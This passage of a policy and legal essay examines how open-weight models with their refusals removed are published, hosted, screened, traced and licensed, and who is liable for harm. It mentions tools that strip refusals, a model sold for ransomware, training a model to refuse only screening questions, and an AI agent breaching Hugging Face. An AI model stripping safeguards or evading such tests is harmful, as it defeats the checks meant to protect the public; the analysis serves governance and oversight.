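These are strong arguments for letting people modify a model and use it themselves, but weaker ones for letting anyone publish the result. OpenAI kept its modified versions private and still learned what it needed to know. A novelist who wants fewer refusals can make her own version for a few dollars, so a limit on publication would not necessarily stop her.

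Supporters of free publication can reply that criminals can also spend a few dollars, so the limit would mostly inconvenience people who lack the skill or equipment to modify a model. This is partly true, but convenience affects criminals too. Production of safety-removed models rose sharply after a tool made refusals much easier to remove. Many of the people who made them evidently would not have done so when it was harder.

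Whether people should be free to publish a modified model therefore depends on what the base model can do. For a small model that writes explicit fiction and gives unreliable advice about crime, the benefits to ordinary users probably outweigh the extra harm. It is harder to defend publishing a version of GLM-5.3 that never refuses to attack a computer network, because the people who gain most from a ready-made copy include those who could not have made one themselves.

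## What can be asked of the sites that host models?

A regulator may never learn who Marta is, but it can easily find the site that stores Heron-Noir. Hugging Face and Civitai have staff, offices and bank accounts, and either can delete a file or close a user's account in minutes. There are also far fewer hosts than modifiers, so a rule for hosts would be easier to enforce.

### What a host does

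Besides storing models, a host helps people find them. Hardly anyone would otherwise come across Heron-Noir among more than three million models. Hugging Face has a search engine, a trending list and a download count for each model. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) describes Hugging Face as the place where a model's files, documentation, licence and discussions come together. An uploader can require users to accept conditions or request access before they download a model.

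Some hosts also help people make models. Civitai users can merge two models on the site without their own hardware, according to Kang and colleagues. Civitai has also let users offer other users money to make a model or image they want, through a system called Bounties. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. Nearly 3,000 were for LoRA adapters, and rewards averaged between $5 and $6.

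The more a host does, the more can be asked of it. A host can stop recommending a model, and if it also runs the model, as Hugging Face does in its Spaces, it can check the requests and answers. AI Forensics, whose test Spaces had received mostly sexual requests, recommended filtering requests and scanning the resulting images, according to ThreatCluster's *Hugging Face Hosts AI Models Enabling Non-Consensual Deepfakes*. Such filters wouldn't affect downloaded copies, but they would stop people who don't know how to run a model themselves.

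### Hugging Face's rules

When Hugging Face revised its content policy in 2023, it emphasised users' consent to what they see and people's consent to how content represents them, according to its *Announcing our new Community Policy*. The policy prohibits sexual content involving minors, sexual content made without consent and the disclosure of private information, according to *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, a page in ConductAtlas' archive of websites' terms.

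Hugging Face also prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. It can delete content that breaks the rules and suspend the uploader's account. A milder option, recorded in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content*, is to make the content less prominent. ConductAtlas notes that Hugging Face also reserves the right to act case by case against content outside the listed categories.

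These rules don't clearly settle whether Heron-Noir is allowed. A model without refusals may write malicious code when asked, but its maker may have designed it for fiction.

Hugging Face has not explained how it decides which modified models to remove. In early October 2026, it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. On 11 November, Stokel-Walker reported that similar models were still available. The uploader of the removed model offered another safety-removed version of GLM-5.3, which was gated and did not mention attacks in its name. A different account described its version as built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

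The code-hosting site GitHub explains more clearly how it decides. For tools that could produce abusive imagery, it considers how a project is configured and marketed, what its documentation says and which sites it links to, according to GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*. For security software, GitHub assumes good intentions and allows tools with both good and bad uses, according to its *Active Malware or Exploits*. It restricts such a tool only in rare cases of very widespread abuse.

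Hugging Face could adopt the same approach, which would give it grounds to remove a model marketed for writing ransomware and leave Heron-Noir up. But uploaders could evade a rule based on marketing as easily as a legal ban based on advertised purpose.

Enforcement has also been patchy where the policy is clear. In July 2025, Transformer sent Hugging Face links to models plainly meant for making pornography of celebrities. The company removed some of the models but did not ban the accounts that had uploaded the most. It said its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report it.

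Reporting a model on Hugging Face can be awkward for a victim because the report opens a public discussion, according to the company's *Moderation*. A woman who used the report form for an adapter that generates her likeness would draw attention to it, although she can email the company instead.

### How payment companies changed Civitai

Civitai tightened its rules on real people in several steps. In August 2024 it banned Bounties that asked for depictions of them, but Ghosh and colleagues still found such requests on the site when they wrote their 2026 study.

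Civitai had also been placing a notice on requests for real people. It said that only non-commercial images suitable for work were allowed and told the person depicted how to ask for removal. Ghosh and colleagues identified 323 requests for real people, of which 24 were sexual or otherwise adult. The notice mattered most on the adult requests, but it was missing from ten of them, compared with about one in seven of the others, though 24 is a small number.

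404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers* reports that in spring 2025, Civitai stopped people from earning money from content that showed real people and made that content harder to find. These changes did not satisfy its payment processors. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that Civitai lost its card processor and announced that it would suspend card payments from 23 May.

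On 22 May, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image based on a real person, however innocent. According to its announcement, *Policy Update* (2025), the site had to make the change that week to continue talks with specialist payment companies. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also cited new American and European rules. The one-week deadline suggests that the payment companies influenced the timing more than the lawmakers did.

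Nobody has properly measured what the ban achieved. Ghosh and colleagues stopped collecting data four months before it, so their figures can serve only as a baseline. The best available evidence is two counts reported by 404 Media. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and by July, two months later, more than 5,000 of them had reappeared on Hugging Face. The other nine-tenths or so had not been found there, although some may have moved to other sites.

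The models that reappeared were harder to find. Their uploaders gave them names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not bring them up. Users needed a separate index that the archivists had built. A determined person could still get the models, but someone browsing out of curiosity probably wouldn't.

Payment companies are a crude substitute for a regulator. They can act in days, but they answer to their shareholders and publish no reasons that an uploader could appeal against. Their pressure also affected lawful material. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, where many Civitai users had moved, restricted pornographic models in general as well as models of celebrities. Payment companies also have much less leverage over a host that doesn't depend on selling images or memberships to the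 public.

### The Digital Services Act

In the EU, the main law for hosts is the Digital Services Act of 2022. A host isn't liable for illegal content stored by a user if it doesn't know about the content, and removes it promptly after finding out. The host must give people an electronic way to report illegal content, decide on each report and tell the uploader why it removed something. A precise notice that makes the illegality obvious counts as knowledge, so a host that ignores one risks losing its protection from liability.

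All but the smallest platforms must also let users appeal and must suspend those who frequently post clearly illegal material. Hugging Face uploaders who disagree with a decision can complain to the company or go to a certified dispute settlement body, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

How useful the Act is against derivative models depends on what counts as illegal content. The Act defines it as information that breaks EU law or a member state's law, either in itself or through a related activity. No EU law prohibits a text model just because it lacks refusals. If the threatened neighbour reported Heron-Noir, the Act would not require Hugging Face to remove it.

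A report about an adapter for generating images of a real person is more likely to succeed. National laws on privacy, image rights or abuse imagery may make the file or its distribution unlawful, even if the EU's new ban on sexual imagery tools applies only to complete AI systems. But a moderator would have to judge the file under laws that differ between countries, without being able to see what it produces until someone runs it.

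The Act also rules out any general obligation on hosts to monitor everything they store, so a government that ordered Hugging Face to check every model for missing safeguards could face a legal challenge. Hugging Face may still screen uploads voluntarily without losing its protection.

### Section 230 and the Take It Down Act

American law gives hosts much more protection. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a website may not be treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Parchomovsky (2026) concludes that Section 230 shields the platforms where people share deepfakes. He adds that suing deepfake makers usually fails too, because they are hard to identify and can't afford to pay.

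Whether Section 230 also covers model weights is unsettled, but the argument that it does is fairly strong. Marta provided the weights, a file of numbers is information in the ordinary sense, and anyone suing the host over Heron-Noir would be blaming the host for publishing it.

A victim could reply that a model, unlike a post, is a product that does things. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, because their claim concerned the company's own design. But the host didn't design Heron-Noir, so this precedent would help the victim more in a case against Marta.

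The protection is weaker for what a host does itself. If Hugging Face runs a model, it has arguably helped create the model's answers. Courts also disagree about recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), one appeals court treated a platform's recommendations as its own speech, while other appeals courts have protected them. Listing a model as trending could therefore carry more legal risk for a host than storing it.

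Section 230 has never blocked federal criminal prosecutions. It protects websites that remove objectionable material in good faith, so Hugging Face has little reason to fear a lawsuit from an uploader whose model it deletes.

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms that mainly carry user content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

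The Act applies to "visual depictions", and an adapter isn't one. If an adapter's page displays a sexual sample image of a woman, she can demand that the host take down the image. The host could comply and still leave the adapter online, where people could use it to make thousands more. Congress could close this gap by extending the removal duty to files made specifically to depict an identifiable person sexually, without covering general-purpose models.

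Some victims have sued the companies that make the models. *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026) reports that new plaintiffs joined a lawsuit against Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and Stability AI in July, alleging that people used the companies' tools to make sexually explicit images of the plaintiffs as children.

### Screening uploads

Hosts already scan models for malicious software. Hugging Face works with the security company Protect AI and shows users the results before they download a model, according to *Hugging Face*, a page from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes how one security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site in November 2026 and found five that were malicious. Scanning at this scale is therefore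 clearly possible. People had downloaded those five models 2,428 times, so Hugging Face's own checks had evidently missed them.

Missing refusals are harder to detect than malware. In the largest of those malware campaigns, the uploader attached a Windows program to the end of the model file, where a scanner can look for it. A model's refusals are not stored in a separate part of the file, so a host has to rely on the model's description or test its behaviour.

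Classifying descriptions takes little compute, but even a very accurate classifier would wrongly flag many models because safety-removed models are so rare. Suppose 12,000 of 3 million models are safety-removed and the classifier is right 99% of the time. It would correctly flag 11,880 models, but it would also flag 1% of the other 2,988,000, or 29,880. More than 70% of the flags would be mistakes, so a host that deleted every flagged model would do more damage to ordinary users than to its targets. Hosts could instead use the classifier to choose which models to examine more closely.

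A refusal test would give better evidence. Hugging Face's collection grew by roughly 90,000 models a month between September 2025 and November 2026. Running 330 test requests through a model the size of Heron costs about five cents in computing at full efficiency. Even at ten times that price, testing 90,000 models would cost about $43,000 a month. Most uploads are smaller than Heron and many aren't language models, though the largest need dozens of expensive chips to load. That seems affordable for a company of Hugging Face's size. Engineers would also have to make the test work with every file format and match each adapter to its base model.

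Deciding what to do with a model that fails is harder. Mistral-7B-v0.1 would fail, because it never had safeguards to remove. Heron-Noir would probably fail too, although Marta weakened its refusals by accident. A host could look for a large change from the base model instead, but only if the uploader had named the base model correctly. A dishonest uploader could also train a model to refuse only the test questions.

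Some people have good reasons for wanting a model that refuses less. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's own systems in 2026, the company tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It used the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The incident suggests that a host would sometimes hurt the people protecting computer networks if it deleted every permissive model. It doesn't prove that they need versions with the safeguards removed, because GLM-5.2 was an original release.

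Hosts could reduce the workload by reviewing only popular models. Choksi and colleagues cite research showing that fewer than 1% of models on Hugging Face receive most of the downloads. One percent of the current total is about 33,000 models, which is few enough to test automatically, with people then reviewing the doubtful cases.

This plan, like a legal threshold based on reach, could take effect too late. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and installed password-stealing software. In May 2026, it reached the trending list and had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. A review that starts at a set number of downloads would have to happen within hours.

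### Labels and search results

Labeling a model would be less drastic than removing it. Many people who remove a model's safeguards already tag it as lacking them. The security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models tagged this way. Hugging Face also has a tag for content that isn't suitable for all audiences, which shows visitors a warning before they see the page.

Hugging Face could require a similar tag for any model whose refusals somebody has deliberately removed, and copy it automatically to derivatives that name the model as their base. Jonas's compressed copy would then carry the same warning as the original. This is easy to do for millions of models because uploaders supply the information, and a wrong label doesn't block downloads. The firm with the writing app would benefit most, since it could learn before launch that its model needs an outside filter.

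A label won't deter somebody who is looking for a model without safeguards, and may help them find it. A host could counter this by leaving labelled models out of its trending list and general search results, while still letting people with a direct link download them. But if uploaders lose most of their audience by labelling a model, some will describe their models falsely. The host would then need to penalise false descriptions, and to detect them by occasionally testing whether models refuse harmful requests.

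### Age and identity checks

Checking the identity of everyone who downloads a model would be expensive and intrusive. Many downloads come from programs running on servers, and researchers and companies would have to hand over identity documents for models that are nearly all harmless. An age check makes more sense for sexually explicit image models, to keep children away, but it wouldn't prevent an adult from abusing someone's likeness.

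Checks on uploaders would affect far fewer people. 10a Labs' figures imply that about 1,800 accounts had published safety-removed models or compressed copies of them by early 2026. Choksi and colleagues found 247,838 accounts that had published any model by December 2024. A host could ask for identification only from people who publish high-risk models, such as versions of the most capable base models with refusals removed.

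If hosts collected the identities of people who upload modified models, they could ban somebody without that person returning the next day under another name, and police and victims would have someone to contact. But this would also put some people with good reasons for anonymity at risk. A modifier in China who removes censorship about Tibet could face serious danger if a list of names leaked, and Hugging Face has recently suffered a break-in. If a host collects identities, a separate verification company could hold them and disclose them only under a court order.

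### Known copies and shared blocklists

A host that removes a file can also block people from uploading the identical file again. It computes a hash, a short code that identifies the file, and compares it with the hashes of new uploads. Civitai identified its models with such hashes, and the researchers who gave 404 Media their list of deleted models had recorded them. Hugging Face could have used that list to find re-uploaded copies, even renamed ones.

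This method needs few computing resources at any scale. Each fingerprint is 32 bytes, so a list of 50,000 would take up 1.6 megabytes, less than a typical phone photograph. Two different files practically never share a fingerprint, so hardly any innocent uploads would match by chance.

Sharing the list would extend the effect to other sites. With a shared list, Ollama could have immediately identified the malicious file that stayed on its site after Hugging Face disabled it. Child protection organisations already share hashes of known abuse images with technology companies, so hosts could start with adapters made to generate such images, since there is almost no disagreement about those.

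Fingerprint matching fails when the file changes. Jonas's compressed copy of Heron-Noir has a different hash from Marta's original, and a slightly altered copy would too. A blocklist would therefore stop unchanged copies, like those the Civitai archivists apparently made, but miss most compressed ones.

A shared list also spreads mistakes. 404 Media found two models of Vladimir Putin among those that had moved to Hugging Face, and people might want them for satire. If every host automatically adopted one host's broad ban, no host would carry such models. Each entry should record the reason for removal so that other hosts can apply their own rules, and uploaders should be able to appeal.

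### Would people just go elsewhere?

One argument for removals is that three accounts made about half of all compressed copies of safety-removed models. Another is that removals make these models less visible to ordinary users, who are more likely to download what a search engine or a familiar program offers them. Partly for this second reason, *Deepfakes on Demand*, by Hawkins and colleagues, recommended enforcing existing bans more consistently, even though many copies were already in circulation.

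However, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) points out that Civitai's ban could not remove copies people had already made. The archiving effort began before the ban took effect. Its Discord channel had hundreds of members, some of whom shared software for moving models to Hugging Face in batches. Announcing a ban in advance gives uploaders time to collect their files, but it also gives archivists time to copy them.

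Private sharing is common even among people with nothing to hide. Twelve of the 19 creators whom Kang and colleagues interviewed shared models in private Discord groups, and six of them listed no other outlet. If large hosts became much stricter, more creators might turn to private groups. Researchers would then find it harder to count the models, and victims would have no page to report.

Modifiers can also use hosts abroad. An American or European rule would have little force against a site with no business in either place, and ModelScope is already a large Chinese alternative. Professional criminals will make the effort to use a foreign host, while a teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate may not. However, the teenager could use a nudification service instead.

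Removing a file therefore seems most worthwhile when it has a narrow harmful purpose, especially if the host acts before many people have downloaded it. If a general text model has been online for months, deleting it may do little except send people who still want it to another account. Labeling it better and ranking it lower would probably achieve nearly as much, with less disruption for legitimate users.

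### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia may soon make many of these decisions. According to *'The planets aligned': Nvidia confirms $12.9bn Hugging Face deal* (Hale, 2026), the chipmaker confirmed in September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Stokel-Walker writes that the purchase makes Hugging Face's handling of its own content policy even more pressing.

Nvidia can afford every kind of screening described here. It also has much more to lose than an independent Hugging Face would if a government blames the site for an attack. But it sells the chips people use to train and run open models, so it has a commercial reason to keep the selection as large as possible.

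A general commitment to openness would not settle how Nvidia should treat models whose safeguards have been removed. Nvidia could keep the site free and accept competitors' models while deleting every derivative marketed for crime, or it could leave those derivatives online and rank its own models first in search results. Researchers and regulators would learn more from a published record of what the site removes, why and how quickly. That record would also show whether the rules apply equally to Nvidia's customers and its rivals.

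## Can a derivative be traced, and do licences bind those who use it?

A host can pass a warning label from Heron-Noir to Jonas's compressed copy only if Jonas has said which model he compressed. Alder's licence has a similar weakness, because someone who downloads the copy may never learn that Alder set any conditions. The label and the licence both depend on a record of where the model came from, and for now uploaders write that record themselves.

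### What a model's page records

When an uploader names a base model, Hugging Face displays that name on the new model's page and lets visitors search for models derived from the same base. The uploader of a merged model can list several base models.

The field for naming a model's parent is optional and nobody verifies it, as Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA*. They cite research by Horwitz and colleagues, who found that more than 60% of models on the site had no documented parent. Some of those models may have been trained from scratch and have no parent. Others name their parent only in a configuration file, as examples in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) show.

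When an uploader does name a parent, the name can be wrong. In *Spanner*, Matthew Ritch compared the weights of Hugging Face models and found several whose listed parent may be wrong. Researchers make such mistakes too. One set of test pairs that Ritch used listed an Nvidia model as a derivative of Qwen2.5-7B, but the model's own page listed a smaller parent.

Other documentation is also patchy, even for models that people use. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated standardised lists of "ingredients" for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The lists often lacked details such as a model's limitations.

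### How use restrictions disappear

Some licences forbid harmful uses. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to these restrictions as people build on each other's models. They collected 2,142,823 public Hugging Face repositories in October 2025 and identified 1,033,781 links between a model and its parent. They then traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with use restrictions, up to ten steps away. Heron-Noir would be one step from Heron, and Jonas's copy would be two.

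The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps:

share after h steps = (1/2)^(h ÷ 1.31)

On this curve, 59% of models show a restriction after one step, 35% after two and 12% after four.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether the public licence information about a model and its ancestors was enough to tell which terms applied. One step from the original, it was enough for only 38% of models. The share was above half at some of the next few steps, then fell to 26% at step six and 9% at step seven. They call seven steps the "governance horizon" because the information is enough for fewer than a fifth of models at that point. The name makes the records sound better than they are, since they are already inadequate for most direct derivatives.

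Openness alone doesn't seem to cause the loss. Xu and colleagues made a rough comparison with Python software packages, which list the other packages they need in machine-readable form. Their licences also became less strict over the first two steps, but then stayed about as strict.

They also simulated two remedies. In one, the site copied a parent's licence to any derivative without one. This did not extend the seven-step limit when it reached fewer than half of the models with missing licences, partly because many families had no licence at the top to copy. In the other, every model had to have a declared licence, and the site presumed restrictions if there was nothing to inherit. This extended the limit to an average of 8.5 steps at 50% enforcement and 19.8 at 75%, but some of the improvement may come from presuming restrictions that the models' makers did not intend.

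The study covers what people can see on public pages. A restriction that is missing from Jonas's page could still bind him in law.

### Labels without licences

Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, let people use, change and share a model for almost any purpose, but anyone who passes the model on must include the licence text and keep the copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked whether people do this. They traced 124,278 chains, each from a training dataset through a model to an application on GitHub, and audited those in which all three had permissive labels.

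Of the 4,077 models in those chains, 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of GitHub applications. Among applications that used a model with both, only 5.75% kept the model's copyright notice.

The 95.8% figure measures missing documents, but a visitor who sees the label "MIT" can still look up the standard terms. Xu and colleagues filled in those terms themselves, so a page could pass their test but fail the one used by Jewitt and colleagues.

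Jewitt and colleagues warn that without the licence text, people who reuse a model may have no valid permission. They may be right, but a developer who labelled its own model "MIT" would probably struggle to convince a court that it had given no permission. The missing notice matters more for tracing, because later users would look there for the original developer's name.

### Comparing weights

The weights are a better record of where a model came from. Fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly, so Heron-Noir's weights remain far closer to Heron's than to those of an independently trained model.

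*Spanner* measures the difference between two models as an angle, from 0° for identical models to about 90° for unrelated ones. It describes each layer by how it relates words in both models' vocabularies, so it can compare models of different sizes. Ritch tested the method on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. With the cutoff set to allow 1% false matches, it found 96.7% of the related pairs. An older method, AWM, found all of the related pairs, but AWM's creators had assembled the test set. AWM also can't compare models that split text into tokens differently.

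Other researchers have had similar success with simpler measurements. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, distinguished without error between models that shared a base and models that only belonged to the same company's series. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, reduced each model to eight numbers. On their scale from 0 to 1, unrelated pairs in the main test scored at most 0.23 and related pairs at least 0.91.

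Such baselines are needed to interpret a score. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between a Huawei model and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued over the number for days before anyone compared it with the typical range for unrelated models, about 0.3 to 0.7.

Their own tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model's 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes. In a small test, it identified the right parent for all 13 models they scored and made no false matches in 107 comparisons. At that speed, checking the roughly 90,000 models that Hugging Face gains each month would take 3,000 hours of computer time, enough to keep just over four computers running constantly. Hugging Face could therefore fill in many of the blank fields itself.

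The tool can also estimate how much each parent model contributed to a merge, because most merges are close to a weighted average of their parents. One merge's author had published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, and the tool estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. But it needs a list of possible parents, and gives misleading proportions if the real parent isn't on it.

People can also disguise a model by rearranging its weights in ways that don't affect its answers. Ritch designed his method to ignore many such rearrangements. Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim that their method would still work if someone retrained a model extensively. Comparing weights also can't detect distillation, in which one model learns by imitating another's answers, because the two models share no weights.

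### Comparing answers

An investigator can't read the weights of a model that a company offers only through an app. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, compare models' answers to multiple-choice questions instead. Unrelated models can give the same correct answers, so they choose 40 questions that the base model consistently gets wrong and that an unrelated model tends to answer differently. A suspect model that makes the same unusual mistakes probably has the same origin.

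One study tested a method for tracing derivatives on 770 pairs drawn from 56 models, including fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled versions. At a false-match rate of 1%, the method found 87.8% of related pairs, while the best of four earlier methods found 19.4%. At that rate, an investigator who compared one suspect model with 100 unrelated base models would still expect about one false match.

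A match also doesn't prove that somebody copied the weights, because a distilled model may have learned the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues did not test models altered to avoid detection, and they advise against basing enforcement on a match alone.

### Planting a fingerprint

Alder could make Heron easier to recognise by planting a fingerprint before release. Older methods train a model to give a secret reply to a secret question. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) tested two of these methods and found that ordinary fine-tuning usually erased the fingerprints.

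Their alternative spreads a faint pattern through all of a model's answers on one subject or in one language, such as French. For each token, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the developer trains the model to choose green ones slightly more often. Readers don't notice, but the developer can count them. If half the vocabulary is green, a simplified version of the test is:

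z = (green share − 0.5) ÷ √(0.25 ÷ number of tokens)

If 52% of 10,000 tokens are green, z is 0.02 ÷ 0.005, or 4. Chance alone would produce a score that high about once in 30,000 tests. With 200,000 tokens, a green share of 50.5% would be enough to reach that score, so the method still works after fine-tuning has weakened the pattern. Gloaguen and colleagues used 1,000 questions, which cost roughly $0.20.

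The fingerprint survived every test on three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. However, someone who knew it was in French could block French questions, and a developer can't add a fingerprint to copies that people have already downloaded.

| Source | Evidence | After fine-tuning | After merging | After compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Spanner* | Weights | 1° from the parent after 100 training steps | 8° from each parent in an equal mix | 1° at 8 bits per weight, 15° at 4 bits |
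| Bin Adil and Aamir | Weights | Right parent for all 13 models scored, most of them fine-tuned | Proportions within 1.1 percentage points in one test | 4-bit copy scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model |
| He and colleagues | Weights | Similarity of at least 0.97 | Not reported separately | Similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers | 87.8% of related pairs, all changes combined | Included in the 87.8% | Included in the 87.8% |
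| Gloaguen and colleagues | Planted pattern | Found in every test | Not in the main tests | Found in every test |

### Finding the person

An investigator can use these methods to trace Heron-Noir back to Heron, but not to Marta. The weights don't contain her name, and a planted fingerprint would have been put there by Alder and would be identical in every derivative.

If the investigator also had Heron-Noir's weights, they could show that Jonas's copy was closer to Heron-Noir than to Heron, which would point to Marta's username. They would also need upload dates, because the method in *Spanner* doesn't show which of two related models came first. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, heavy compression, to 4 bits per weight or fewer, can change the weights about as much as light fine-tuning does. Their tool may then not show whether Jonas compressed Heron itself or a modified version.

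The investigator would need the host's account records or other evidence from outside the model to link a username to a person. They would also have to test the model's behaviour, because they couldn't tell from its ancestry whether it still refuses harmful requests.

### What licences forbid

Even if Alder identified Marta, it could complain only if she had broken the licence. MIT and Apache 2.0 would both let her deliberately remove Heron's refusals and publish the result, as long as she kept the required notices. OpenAI's gpt-oss and many of Alibaba's Qwen models use Apache 2.0, so enforcing licences would do little to stop versions of some very popular base models with their safeguards removed.

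Other licences restrict what people do with a model. Responsible AI Licences, for example, can prohibit using it for surveillance or to generate misinformation. Google's terms for Gemma 3 also prohibit attempts to get around safety filters, and require people who share a derivative to pass the restrictions on. The same clause covers deliberately steering the model to break Google's use policy, so it may apply to someone who removes trained refusals even if those refusals are not a "filter". Marta would have a good defence under such terms because she weakened Heron's refusals by accident.

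### Which safety terms can an open-source licence contain?

A developer that adds restrictions to its licence may no longer qualify for the EU's lighter rules for open-source models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an open-source licence must generally allow use for any purpose, but it may include "specific, safety-oriented terms" for areas where use would seriously threaten public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate and based on objective criteria that don't unfairly single anyone out.

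A ban on using Heron to develop biological weapons would probably qualify. A ban on removing its refusals is more doubtful, because the guidelines define modification as a right to alter the model freely "without any payment requirements or other restrictions". Alder could argue that this ban is in effect a limit on dangerous uses, but it would also apply to a novelist who removes the refusals so that Heron will write violent scenes.

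The guidelines are more permissive about measures that help with tracing. A licence can require people to credit the original developer, so Alder could require every derivative to name Heron. Alder could also verify users before they download the model, provided the checks didn't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. It would then know who Marta was, but not who Jonas was, because he got the model from her page.

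### Are weights protected by copyright?

The guidelines describe open-source licensing as a system that "makes use of copyright". This works for software because people write it, and Jewitt and colleagues note that courts have treated the conditions of open-source software licences as enforceable under copyright. Copyright may not cover a model's weights, because it generally protects human creative work and an automated training process calculates the weights. A developer could argue that its staff made creative choices about the data and the design, but it is uncertain whether those choices are enough to protect the resulting numbers.

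Whether copyright covers the weights matters most for people who never dealt with Alder, such as Jonas. If it does, he needs Alder's permission to copy them, wherever he found them. If it doesn't, Alder has to rely mainly on a contract, which normally binds only those who agreed to it. Marta may have accepted Alder's terms before downloading Heron, but Jonas downloaded Heron-Noir from her page and may not have accepted any terms.

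An adapter would be even harder to control. Its file contains none of Alder's weights, so Alder might have to base its claim on the copy of Heron that Marta used for training.

### Contract terms for reporting changes

Base developers may also want to know what others have changed in their models. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, notes that EU rules don't require modifiers to tell the original developer anything. The European Commission's guidelines also don't specify who must document a change too small to make the modifier a provider. Orrick takes this to suggest that the original provider remains responsible, unless the modifier releases the model under its own name.

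Orrick therefore suggests that developers require customers to report modifications promptly, supply enough documentation to meet the AI Act's requirements, and allow audits. Customers could also agree to limits on what they change, and to reimburse the developer for the cost of extra paperwork and any fines their own breaches cause.

These terms suit a company that sells a model to known business customers, but they would be much less useful to Alder, which doesn't know most of its users and couldn't read reports from thousands of hobbyists. Orrick also warns that such terms could endanger a model's open-source status. A duty to name the base model would give less information, but it fits an open licence and a host could check it automatically.

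### Have developers enforced these terms?

It is unclear whether any base developer has enforced a use restriction against a model whose safeguards have been removed. Gloaguen and colleagues state that no precedent has established whether restrictive model licences are enforceable. Developers may still have tried to enforce them, since they can privately ask an uploader or a host to take a model down.

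Developers don't seem to enforce their terms consistently, if they enforce them at all. Meta and Google both restrict how people may use Llama and Gemma, but the versions with safeguards removed that Hawkins and colleagues tested in 2024 were publicly available.

Developers have practical reasons not to sue. A lawsuit against an anonymous hobbyist would cost far more than it could recover, and it might discourage people who build useful things on the model. A court could also rule that weights have no copyright protection, which would weaken the developer's licence against everyone else. A request to the host is cheaper, and the host can act on it under its own rules without settling the copyright question.

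## Who pays when a derivative model causes harm?

Someone hurt by a modified model has much the same problem as a developer enforcing a licence, because the person most at fault may be anonymous or have no money. Suppose Marta removed all of Heron's refusals on purpose this time, with the rest of the story unchanged. The firm built its writing app on Jonas's copy of Heron-Noir. A subscriber used the app to write hundreds of threats to a neighbour, who developed an anxiety disorder and lost €30,000 in earnings and treatment costs.

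The subscriber harmed her on purpose and is clearly liable. If the subscriber can't pay, she needs another defendant. She could argue that one of the others was careless, which is a claim in negligence, or that one of them supplied a defective product.

### Suing for carelessness

In most English-speaking countries, a negligence claim succeeds only if the defendant owed the victim a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm.

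Duty is a serious obstacle because courts seldom hold one person liable for a stranger's crime. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty of care, when marketing and distributing handguns, to people shot with illegally obtained ones. Criminals would foreseeably get some of the guns, but that wasn't enough to create a duty. Courts are more likely to find a duty when the defendant could control the wrongdoer or added to the danger.

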